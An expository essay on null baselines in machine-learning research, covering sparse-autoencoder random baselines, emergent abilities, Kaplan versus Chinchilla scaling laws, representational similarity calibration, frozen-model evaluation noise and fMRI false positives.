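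- A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- A frozen encoder has random weights. Only the thresholds for activity and the decoder learn.

The abstract reports that these baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 vs. 0.90), probing (0.69 vs. 0.72) and editing (0.73 vs. 0.72). The probing test selects the single latent that best separates examples of a concept from other text, then measures how well it predicts the concept. The editing test changes latents to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without affecting others, such as the language spoken there.

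These scores come from different baselines. The table gives results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. The second column is a new calculation of the largest component that each unit-length direction can acquire perpendicular to its starting direction.

| Version of the SAE | Largest learned component | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
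|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, directions matched to the data | 0 | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
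| Frozen encoder | 1 | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No baseline in the table matches the fully trained SAE on both tests. The frozen decoder that scores 0.69 on probing reaches only 0.55 on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder that scores 0.73 on editing reaches 0.66 on probing. The best frozen decoder for probing also isn't completely random, because the team drew its directions to match the covariance of real activations.

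Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons, which covered two types of SAE, two language models and three layers in total. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three seeds per version, the tests had little power, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions perform equally well.

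### How much a cosine limit of 0.8 allows

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen decoder can hardly learn any meaningful directions. They calculate that, in the 2,304-dimensional activation space, a given feature has a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the allowed range of any of the 73,728 starting directions. The calculation is correct, but a direction can be useful without matching a feature exactly.

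If r is the starting direction, the decoder can learn any direction of the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u has length 1 and is at right angles to r. Almost any feature is nearly at right angles to a random r, so u can point almost exactly along it, which gives d a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. Without learning, the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09. The limit therefore leaves considerable room for learning.

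In the table, SAEs appear to use that room. Tightening the limit from 0.80 to 0.95 lowers the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, and completely freezing the directions lowers it to 0.562. This last drop is larger than it looks, because an edit that does nothing already scores 0.5. The score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others alone, and such an edit scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above that baseline, and the frozen decoder only 0.06.

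On Meta's Llama-3-8B, the editing test barely distinguishes trained SAEs from frozen ones. One frozen SAE explained none of the variance and scored 0.5 on probing, which is chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAE of the same type scored 0.527 on editing.

Probing scores hardly change as the limit on the decoder tightens, but probing uses the latents' activity, which comes from the encoder. The encoder still learns in every version with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, so these baselines don't remove what probing measures. The frozen encoder is a better null for probing and interpretability. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE's average score was 0.90. The frozen encoder still scored 0.638 on probing, well above chance, because even random combinations of a trained model's activations carry information.

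Korznikov and colleagues can reply that they count a feature as recovered only if some direction has a cosine above 0.8 with it, which a soft-frozen decoder will almost never achieve. By this standard, an SAE can do well on the usual tests without recovering the features. That is a good reason to distrust the tests, but it doesn't show that fully trained SAEs fail to recover features. Korznikov and colleagues also describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

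### Recovering planted features

The team directly tested whether SAEs could recover planted directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them together with random strengths. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents.

When all features were equally common, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200). The fourth type, TopK, which allows exactly 20 active latents per input, recovered 99.9%, so the features were recoverable. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types recovered 7–9%, mainly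 the most common ones.

This is stronger evidence against using reconstruction as a measure of success than the frozen baselines are, because the true features are known. It is less useful for choosing an SAE for a real model, because the artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike those in language. TopK also recovered features best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features, but on Gemma its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one.

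### What a random network can't settle

Even if an explanation fits a trained network and no random one, other explanations may fit the trained network equally well. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable because the available data don't determine a single answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

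A common way to test an explanation is to keep the units it includes, switch off all the others and check whether the output stays the same. If a network has only two units, A and B, and either is enough to produce the correct output, then "A alone" and "B alone" both pass. "A and B together" also passes, because nothing is switched off. Comparison with random networks can't distinguish between these explanations, because all three fit the trained network perfectly. If none of 100 random networks fits as well, each explanation gets the same p-value of 1/101.

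Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple, and both leave out half of the mechanism. What separates the explanations is an experiment that forces one unit to 1 while the input is 0:

| | Output when A is forced to 1 | Output when B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted by "A alone" | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted by "B alone" | 0 | 1 |
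| Predicted by "A and B together" | 1 | 1 |

Adding experiments can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. But in a large network, backup routes may work only on certain inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal them. The paper therefore recommends reporting every explanation that remains. In this example, a researcher who has only switched units off can conclude that either A or B is enough to produce the output, but not that the network relies on A.

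## Scaling findings tested on known curves and unrelated data

Random networks are a useful baseline for claims about a single trained model. Claims about what happens as models grow depend on a trend across many models, so they need a baseline for that trend. A researcher can run the same analysis on a curve whose shape is known, or on unrelated data, and see whether the reported trend still appears. Such tests are relevant to three claims: that language models gain abilities suddenly, that most of a larger training budget should go into a larger model, and that different networks come to represent the world in the same way.

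### Sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists dozens of tasks that small language models fail and larger ones can do. It calls these abilities emergent because extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted them. On a typical plot, scores stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply. If dangerous abilities also appear this way, a larger model could gain one without warning.

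Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring can produce the jump. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L. The table applies this to ten-token answers.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability that all ten are right |
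|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the exact-match score rises from 0.11 to 0.60. These models are a null baseline for sudden change because their accuracy per token improves steadily by construction. A small test set makes the jump look sharper. A model with a true exact-match score of 0.006 has about a 55% chance of getting none of 100 questions right, so it would often seem to lack the ability completely.

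Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation by testing four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers (exact match), performance on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they counted the token changes needed to correct the same answers, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

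Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Two metrics accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had listed by hand. One was exact match, and the other was a multiple-choice grade that gave full credit if the model rated the correct option most likely and no credit otherwise. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without a base rate, because the same two metrics might account for most of the benchmark's results of any kind. A better test is to change the metric while keeping the model's outputs fixed. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps in performance disappeared when the researchers replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

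Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported them. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, on small photographs. As the networks grew, the average error fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff stayed near zero and then rose sharply. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually on single images, but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the score required them to classify every image in a short sequence correctly.

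The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump without any sudden change in the network. Some jumps in language models could still have a different cause, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

All-or-nothing scoring creates a sharp jump only when the questions are of similar difficulty for the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such a score as the probability that a hidden, continuous quantity exceeds a threshold. Suppose the quantity follows a Gaussian distribution across questions, the threshold is 5, and the average rises from 4 to 5 to 6 over three models. If the questions are similar in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the models get 2%, 50% and 98% of them right. If difficulty varies more, with a standard deviation of 2, they get 31%, 50% and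 69% right.

Some jumps also remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at points throughout their training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. It plotted performance against the pre-training loss, the model's average loss on the text it learns from. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain value. The last two are continuous, so a threshold in the scoring can't explain the change. The choice of horizontal axis can't explain it either, because it can stretch or compress a rise but can't keep performance flat over a range of models that are improving.

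If an ability appears at a fixed loss, researchers can partly predict it. Loss falls smoothly with scale, so once they have found the threshold in one model, they can estimate when another will cross it. They can't make this estimate if every model they have tested still has a loss above the threshold.

However, the threshold may not carry over from one model to another. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites two models that have the same perplexity but perform very differently on downstream tasks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that the dispute has no single answer, because whether a jump is real depends on the task and on what counts as mastering it. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that researchers use a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove worked examples from them, and look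 for changes inside the network that precede the visible jump.

GPT-3's arithmetic appeared to improve suddenly largely because of how it was measured, but all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the sudden improvement on the exam questions. In both cases, exact match can still be the right measure for users. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so a model that goes from 11% to 60% correct has become much more useful, even if its accuracy per token rose gradually.

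### How to divide a training budget

Training a language model with N parameters (weights) on D tokens of text takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. With C fixed, a larger model has to be trained on less text. If the best model size grows as C^a, the best amount of text grows as C^(1 − a), so both grow at the same rate when a is 0.5.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated a at 0.73. By their law, ten times the compute calls for a model about 5.5 times as large but only about 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and estimated a in three ways:

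- The first method finds the model with the lowest loss at each level of compute along all the training curves. It gave 0.50.
- The second fixes the compute, trains models of different sizes, and fits a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. It gave 0.49.
- The third fits one formula for the loss to all the runs. It gave 0.46.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its scaling law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, which had used about the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The newer law was therefore better for choosing model size and the amount of training data, but the comparison didn't show why it differed from the earlier law.

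Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, which reduces the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model and took the losses for shorter runs from partway through, when the learning rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule that matched their length.

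### From one scaling law to the other

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They started close to the set-up of Kaplan and colleagues and corrected one suspected fault after another, using models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. Each row of the table keeps the earlier corrections, except that the last row goes back to a learning rate without decay.

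| Correction | Exponent a, OpenWebText2 | Exponent a, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The sequence starts well above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues adjusted that exponent for batch size. Their unadjusted exponent was 0.88.

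The largest correction is to how Kaplan and colleagues counted compute. They left out the last layer, which turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. That layer accounts for about 10% of the computation in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest. Leaving it out makes a 5-million-parameter model look like one with 0.5 million, so a range of sizes that spans a factor of 180 seems to span a factor of about 1,600. As a result, the best model size appears to grow faster with compute than it actually does.

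Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for all models, about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models, this was longer than the ideal length of the whole training run, so these models needed extra text to finish warmup. The estimated best amount of text was therefore too high at small compute budgets and seemed to grow too slowly as compute increased. Porian and colleagues instead used as many warmup tokens as the model had parameters.

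Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed as the explanation, lowered the exponent by only 0.03. The final set-up agreed with the Chinchilla law without any decay. Decay reduces the loss, but in these experiments it had little effect on how best to divide the compute budget between model size and training data.

The last step drops the decay and also sets the learning rate, batch size and β₂ separately for each model size. The shortened-warmup runs had almost no decay, so comparing the last step with them isolates the combined effect of the three tuned settings. Tuning lowers the exponent by 0.105 on RefinedWeb and 0.085 on OpenWebText2. The published runs don't separate the effects of the three settings.

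As in the two-weight network, the order of the changes could have decided how much each one seems to matter. Porian and colleagues ran one more combination on RefinedWeb, which makes it possible to check:

| Last layer and warmup | Original optimizer settings | Tuned optimizer settings |
|---|---|---|
| Both uncorrected | 0.835 | 0.717 |
| Both corrected | 0.602 | 0.497 |

Tuning lowers the exponent by 0.118 before the other two corrections and by 0.105 after them. The effects are nearly additive, so the order matters little here. Tuning alone also gives an exponent close to the adjusted figure of 0.73 from Kaplan and colleagues, which supports their adjustment for batch size.

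Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer on models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the Chinchilla law recommends, which could have favoured the answer they were testing. They argue that the effect is small, because the models most sensitive to tuning had been trained for too few steps, and training them on more text was already the better-tuned option. Their largest models were also much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues. All the faults they found shrink as models grow, so correcting them matters most when researchers extrapolate from small experiments.

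### Refitting the Chinchilla data

The third method of Hoffmann and colleagues uses the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the loss that no model can avoid. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text grows. At the best division of a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger and the text 1% shorter leaves the loss unchanged, which requires αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Substituting D = C/(6N) gives a = β/(α + β).

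Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure, then refitted the formula. They estimated a at 0.513, compared with 0.454 in the original fit. At Chinchilla's training budget, the original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter and the new fit about 20. The lower ratio matches the results of the other two methods and the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla.

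The fault lay in the optimizer that fitted the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting error over their runs instead of adding it up, which made the error so small that the optimizer stopped before reaching the best fit. Rounding made the published formula even less accurate. It uses 0.28 for β instead of 0.2849, which inflates the third term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

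The early stopping also made the estimates look more precise than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which repeats the fit on random resamples of the data. The optimizer barely moved from its starting point in each repeat, so the results were nearly identical and the interval for a ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times as wide and calculated that the original precision would have required roughly 600,000 training runs. One of the lead researchers on the Chinchilla study confirmed that early stopping was the cause.

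*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the data with a different method and got an interval centred near 0.50 and more than 40 times as wide as the original. It reproduced the narrow interval by starting every repeat from the finished fit. The main Chinchilla finding, that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate, held up in both checks.

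### Parabolas fitted to losses with a known answer

Many developers use the second Chinchilla method because fitting parabolas is simple. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, tested it on noiseless losses calculated from the formula above. They knew the correct answer, so any error had to come from the method.

The method recovered the exponent and the best amount of text almost exactly when α and β were both 0.31. When they differed, the exponent was still right, but the estimated amount of text was wrong by the same percentage at every budget.

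The shape of the loss curve explains this. Let w be the natural logarithm of a model's size divided by the best size. At a fixed budget, the part of the loss that depends on w is proportional to

e^(−αw)/α + e^(βw)/β.

If α equals β, this curve is symmetric around w = 0, and so is the fitted parabola. If α is larger, the loss rises faster for models that are too small than for models that are too large, which pushes the parabola's lowest point towards larger models. For 15 evenly spaced sizes between 1/k and k times the best size, a new calculation using the curve's cubic term puts the shift in w at about

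0.114(α − β)(ln k)².

The budget doesn't appear in this expression, so the shift leaves the exponent unchanged. For the published Chinchilla values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the expression gives about 5% too little text when k is 16. In the simulations, the error was 5.1% when k was 16 and 0.3% when k was 2. With α three times β, the corresponding errors were 23% and 1.7%.

In real experiments, researchers also don't know the best size in advance and may centre their range in the wrong place. Czech and colleagues first placed the centre at three times the best amount of text for every budget. The exponent was still correct, but the predicted amount of text was too high, especially when the range was narrow. They then let the centre drift from the correct value at the smallest budget to three times the correct value at the largest. This also biased the exponent, because the error grew with the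 budget. When they combined the drift with very different values of α and β, predictions at 1,000 times the largest simulated budget were up to 35% off.

To estimate the cost, Czech and colleagues applied the second and third methods to data from Meta's Llama 3 study. At the compute budget of the largest Llama 3 model, the parabolas gave a figure for training text about 60% higher than the full formula did. If the formula is right, a developer who used the parabolas would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million.

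The biases in the simulations don't account for most of that figure. When Czech and colleagues simulated the Llama 3 case with a narrow, drifting range, the waste was only 0.2%, or $39,000. Something the simulation left out of the real experiment must explain the rest. Badly centred measurements are a likely cause, since the two methods agreed closely once these were removed along with budgets whose loss curves were nearly flat. For two multimodal models, where α and β differ more, the simulated waste was 8% and 10%.

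### How reliable is the alternative?

The 6.5% figure relies on the third method's answer being correct, but that method has its own problems. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied it to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other parameter values that fitted the data at least as well. They extrapolated the fits to 300 times the largest training budget. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

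Part of this disagreement came from poor optimization, since the standard procedure gave fitting errors 2% to 180% above the best possible. Czech and colleagues reduce the search from five numbers to two by solving directly for E, A and B at any given α and β. But a better search can't remove ambiguity in the data. In an artificial example from Mlodozeniec and Frei, two fits within 1% of the best fitting error still differed by a factor of about 75 in the compute they predicted. These factors concern the loss achievable with a given compute budget, not how to divide that budget, so they don't translate directly into wasted compute.

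The formula itself may also be inaccurate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) found that the formula described the Chinchilla data well when fitted to all of it. Its predictions were noticeably worse when it was fitted only to the smaller budgets and used to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute as the largest of these. Simulated losses can't reveal this fault, because they follow the formula by construction. They can show that a fitting method fails even when its assumptions about the loss are right, but testing those assumptions takes real runs held out of the fit.

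### Do networks converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. They interpreted this as convergence on a shared statistical model of reality. For part of their evidence, they gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compared the activations.

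The two kinds of model have different numbers of units, so researchers can't compare the activations directly. They compare relations between inputs instead. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts by subtracting the average activation vector and calculating the dot product of every pair of inputs within each network. This gives one table of n × n numbers per network, where n is the number of inputs. With K and M for the two tables,

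CKA = ΣK_ij M_ij / √(ΣK_ij² · ΣM_ij²).

The result is 1 if the tables are identical up to scale. Nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information. For each input, it lists the k most similar inputs in each network and calculates the share that the two lists have in common.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked what values these measures take when the two sets of activations are unrelated. For neighbour overlap, each of the other n − 1 inputs has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the second list, so the expected overlap is also k/(n − 1). With k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is about 0.01, whatever the width of the networks.

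For CKA, the baseline grows with the ratio of the width d to the number of inputs n. In a very wide network with random activations, each vector's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot products with other vectors. Both tables of dot products therefore have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike even if the captions belong to other photographs. If the activations are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the expected CKA is about d/(n + d). The table applies this approximation to 1,024 unrelated pairs.

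| Width of both networks | CKA | Overlap of ten nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which usually makes the baseline lower than this. But the baseline still rises with width, so larger models can seem to converge even when they have nothing in common.

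Depth has a similar effect. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. If the scores were independent Gaussian noise, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average in the first case and 3.5 in the second. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller. Gröger and colleagues confirmed the effect by simulating unrelated activations, where the highest CKA was larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

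### Similarity after calibration

To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues built a permutation null. They shuffled which caption went with which photograph, used the same shuffle for every layer, and recalculated the highest score over all layer pairs. Repeating this many times gives a threshold τ that unrelated data exceed at most 5% of the time, and a p-value from the same formula as before. For a raw score s, the calibrated score is

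(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a pair of narrow models with a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 gets 0.20. A pair of wide models with a raw score of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.80 gets 0.25. Most of the apparent gap between 0.60 and 0.85 came from the baseline. It isn't enough to calibrate each layer pair separately and then take the highest result, because picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates it again.

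There is some evidence that subtracting a baseline works here, although it went wrong in the unlearning audit. The calibrated CKA closely matched an existing mathematical correction for the same bias, and in simulations with a planted shared signal, the test's power rose quickly as the signal got stronger.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original comparison on 1,024 photographs with text, using 204 pairs of vision and language models. They measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability.

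| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Procrustes distance measures how well one set of activations fits another after the best possible rotation. Like CKA, it depends on the overall arrangement of all the inputs. Much of the trend in both measures came from width and depth, but the trend in neighbour overlap remained. The same contrast appeared in comparisons of language models with video models, although overlap rose only for the larger video models.

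More capable models therefore agree more about which inputs are most similar, but they don't seem to agree on how similar those inputs are. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues propose the narrower Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods but not on a shared overall geometry. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since a shared geometry would imply shared neighbours but not the reverse. Huh and colleagues also used neighbour overlap, so that part of their evidence still holds.

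The surviving result is evidence that the two networks represent the photographs and captions in related ways, but it doesn't show that they share a model of reality. Two networks could agree on neighbours because both separate animals from buildings, or because they learned from similar web pages. Gröger and colleagues point out that their shuffles require independent inputs, so a dataset with groups of related photographs would again need a group-by-group shuffle.

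The evidence against a shared geometry is weaker than the evidence for shared neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 isn't zero, and the 204 pairs reuse the same models, so they contain less information than 204 independent pairs would. The widest networks had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. At that ratio, CKA can be close to its maximum by chance, which leaves little room for a real similarity to raise it. With 100,000 inputs instead of 1,024, the approximate baseline for networks of width 8,192 falls from 0.89 to 0.08, and a real trend in overall geometry would be much easier to detect.

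## Checking the baseline itself

A null baseline can mislead when it isn't at zero, when it depends on an assumption that the data violate, or when the test is too weak to find anything. Researchers can check for each problem, often without new training runs.

### Gains and losses in an untrained model

Researchers who train a language model on its own solutions increasingly report which problems it starts or stops solving, as well as its average score. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tracked these changes in Qwen3-8B over three rounds of training. As a null baseline, they ran the same evaluations on a frozen copy of the model. Any change in which problems the frozen copy solved was a measurement artifact.

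Researchers often record what a model can do by taking one answer per problem with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. On 200 competition problems, the frozen model solved nine only in the first evaluation and six only in the second. A frozen model is equally likely to gain or lose a problem, and 15 coin flips split 9–6 or more unevenly 61% of the time, so this difference is consistent with chance. The same result in a trained model would seem to show that it lost 1.5 abilities for each one it gained.

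Even greedy decoding can give different answers to the same prompt, because servers process several requests together and the mix of requests can slightly change how numbers are rounded. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that token. On one geometry problem, the frozen model's two answers were identical for the first 1,523 characters, but one then arrived at the correct 180 degrees and the other at 120.

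To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues compared repeated evaluations and found that 16 of the 200 problems changed status with 64 requests in progress at once, but only four did with one request at a time. Batching therefore caused most of the changes, and some of the rest may have come from the server combining the team's requests with those of other customers. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) also compared an untrained model with itself under greedy decoding, with one request per item on a single software build, and found no changes.

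Status changes are more common when the model samples its answers at random. If it solves a problem with probability p, it goes from right to wrong between two independent runs with probability p(1 − p), and from wrong to right with the same probability, so the problem changes status with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.9 this is 18%, so 36 of 200 such problems would change status even if the model stayed the same.

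Xu and colleagues instead drew 128 answers per problem and measured the share that were correct. After the first evaluation, an unsolved problem counted as solved only if its share reached 59%, and a solved one counted as lost only if its share fell below 41%. These thresholds are two standard errors above and below one half. Of 1,163 medium-difficulty problems, 18.9% changed status when the frozen model used greedy decoding, but only 0.8% did under this rule.

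A baseline above zero is still useful if researchers measure it before they interpret the real score. *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier round of the same project in which the team skipped this step. They reported a score of 0.168 as evidence that a model could generate protein structures, but random tokens sent through the same decoder later scored 0.185.

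### One measurement of the null is not enough

Another question is whether training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. One existing statistic is the share of problems that the trained model solves at least once, among those the original model failed in all 128 attempts. For the frozen model, this share was 7 out of 25, or 28%.

The frozen model could score so high because a model that fails a problem 128 times may still be able to solve it. A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts has a 53% chance of failing all of the first 128. If it does, it still has a 47% chance of at least one success in the next 128.

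Each of the frozen model's seven apparent gains was a single correct answer. Requiring two correct answers lowered its score to 0 out of 25, which seemed to solve the problem. Under this stricter rule, one form of self-training scored 1 out of 21 (4.8%), which looked like a small real gain.

The repair failed when Xu and colleagues used more of their data. Each of their training runs had started with an evaluation of the untrained model, which gave them 11 evaluations to compare in 110 ordered pairs. Across these pairs, the stricter rule gave an average of 5.8%, higher than the score for self-training. The original zero was not especially unlikely, since 25 independent problems will show no apparent gains about 22% of the time if the true rate is 5.8%.

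A few repeated evaluations would not have been enough to estimate the null. Estimates based on four of the 11 evaluations ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four were used, and it took nine evaluations to keep every estimate within two percentage points of the full result. The null also has to match the design of the real experiment, including the number of evaluations. On the medium-difficulty problems, a frozen model lost five problems when evaluated twice, but a median of eight when evaluated four times, as in the training runs.

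Xu and colleagues replaced the threshold with a separate test for each problem. They pooled the 11 baseline evaluations, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and compared them with the trained model's 128 attempts using Fisher's exact test. The test assumes that correct answers fall at random among all 1,536 attempts and calculates how often so many would land in the trained model's share. If a problem has two correct answers and both came from the trained model, the probability is

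(128/1,536) × (127/1,535) = 0.007.

The value for a single correct answer is 0.083. The team then limited the expected share of false detections across all problems. To check the new test, they treated each baseline evaluation in turn as if it came from a trained model. They found no gain in any of the 660 individual tests, although this is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.45%.

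With this test, training on a stronger model's solutions improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model almost never solved. Three forms of self-training improved results on zero to two of them. But on the ten problems that the original model had never solved, the difference was not significant, so the evidence for entirely new abilities is inconclusive. All of the evidence comes from one model and 60 competition problems.

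The study lists seven failures in its own measurements, each of which would have supported a false conclusion:

| What went wrong | False conclusion | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer per problem | An untrained model loses more abilities than it gains | A frozen model |
| One correct answer counted as a new ability | Self-training brings 14% of unsolved problems within reach | A frozen model |
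| A fixed limit on answer length | Learning from a stronger model destroys the most abilities | The share of answers cut off, which rose from 16.5% to 65.3% |
| Too few problems | Two training methods do equal damage | A power calculation: the pilot gave 24 changes, and the comparison needed about 249 per method |
| One training seed | One method does less damage than the other | Two more seeds, which reversed the order |
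| Ten prompts in a safety test | Self-training lowers refusals of harmful requests by 10 points | A test with 50 prompts |
| One measurement of the null | Requiring two correct answers removes all false gains | 110 pairs of frozen evaluations |

### False positives in scans of resting brains

Repeating a baseline won't correct a false assumption behind it. In the brain-imaging study described earlier, Eklund and colleagues tested such an assumption by analysing resting scans as if the volunteers had been doing a task on an invented schedule. Any brain region that seemed to respond to the task was a false positive. *Cluster failure revisited* used 1,000 analyses per setting. With that many, a method with a true false-positive rate of 5% should usually give a measured rate between 3.6% and 6.4%.

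Thomas Nichols, one of the researchers, wrote in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) that the software found at least one false cluster in 50% or more of the analyses when it formed clusters from voxels that passed p < 0.01. With the stricter p < 0.001, the rates were much lower but almost always above 5%. Alzforum's *Software Flaw Casts Doubt on Past Task fMRI Studies* gives 70% as the highest rate.

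The formulas for cluster size assume that the correlation between voxels falls with distance along a Gaussian curve, and that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain. In real scans, distant voxels are more strongly correlated than this curve predicts, and the smoothness varies from place to place. Noise therefore forms large clusters more often than the formulas predict.

Permutation tests don't need either assumption. They gave the right false-positive rate in every comparison between two groups of people, but sometimes gave the wrong rate for a single group. The single-group test flips the sign of each person's result at random, so it assumes that noise is equally likely to be positive or negative. Breathing and heartbeat can break this assumption by causing similar artifacts in everyone.

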